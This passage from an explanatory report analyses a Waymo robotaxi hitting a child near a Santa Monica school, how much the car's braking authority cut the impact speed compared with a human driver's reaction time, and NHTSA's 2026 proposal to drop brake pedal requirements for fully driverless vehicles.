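A short delay can produce a gap this large between the two speeds. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking only about a quarter of a second after the car. The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the response time Waymo chose for its model, because a driver who reacted slightly sooner would have hit the girl at a much lower speed.

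The comparison also assumes that the human would have approached at the same 27 km/h. A careful driver might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. NHTSA's (2026) notice opening an investigation lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to TechYes' *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*.

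Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed mattered. A car that slows from 27 to 10 km/h over some distance could, with the same braking, have stopped within that distance from

√(27² − 10²) ≈ 25 km/h.

The Waymo had left a 24 km/h zone about 12 metres earlier. Its fast braking made the crash much less severe, but if it had been driving 3 km/h slower, at that zone's limit, and the girl had stepped out at the same distance, it would probably have stopped just in time.

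### Why these records do not isolate emergency authority

Measuring the effect of letting a car act by itself would require comparing two groups of cars that differ only in whether the car or a human carries out the emergency manoeuvre, but none of these records provides that comparison.

Waymo's cars differ from human-driven ones in many other ways. They have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone, and their continuous planning may have prevented many of the expected crashes long before an emergency developed. Some of the human-driven cars in the benchmark also have automatic emergency braking, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

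The NTSB investigated the Tempe and Ford crashes because people had died. Its reports therefore leave out emergencies in which a supervising driver or the car's automatic braking prevented a crash. Uber's later record cannot make up for this omission, because the company changed its prediction software, braking rules, staffing and test speed at the same time.

A cleaner test would replay recorded emergencies with the same sensors and software, but delay the braking by the time real drivers take to respond. The Santa Monica figures allow a rough version of this test for one crash. At 8 m/s², the car would need about 3 metres to slow from 27 to 10 km/h. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in 0.4 seconds. If the car had only proposed braking at that moment, a driver who needed a full second to respond would have hit the girl at 27 km/h. The car's authority to brake therefore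 cut the impact speed by about 17 km/h. One crash cannot show the average effect, and the calculation assumes that the driver would not have noticed the girl before the signal.

### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

US regulators are preparing for cars in which no human can brake. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to remove the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles without a human driver, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the change would apply only to vehicles designed to be driven solely by software. Self-driving cars with manual controls would keep their pedals.

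The change reported in Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) is only a proposal, although the article makes it sound final. The U.S. Department of Transportation later extended the public comment period by 30 days at a law firm's request.

Without a brake pedal, a passenger could not brake when the software misses a danger. That would rarely matter one second before a crash, but it could when the car is slowly heading toward a hazard that everyone inside can see.

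The proposal keeps the existing limits on stopping distance, with new test procedures for cars that have no brake pedal. These tests check whether a car can stop when its software commands it to, but not whether the software gives the command in time. The brakes of the Volvo in Tempe worked and would have passed such a test. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is developing separate safety requirements for how automated cars behave in real traffic.
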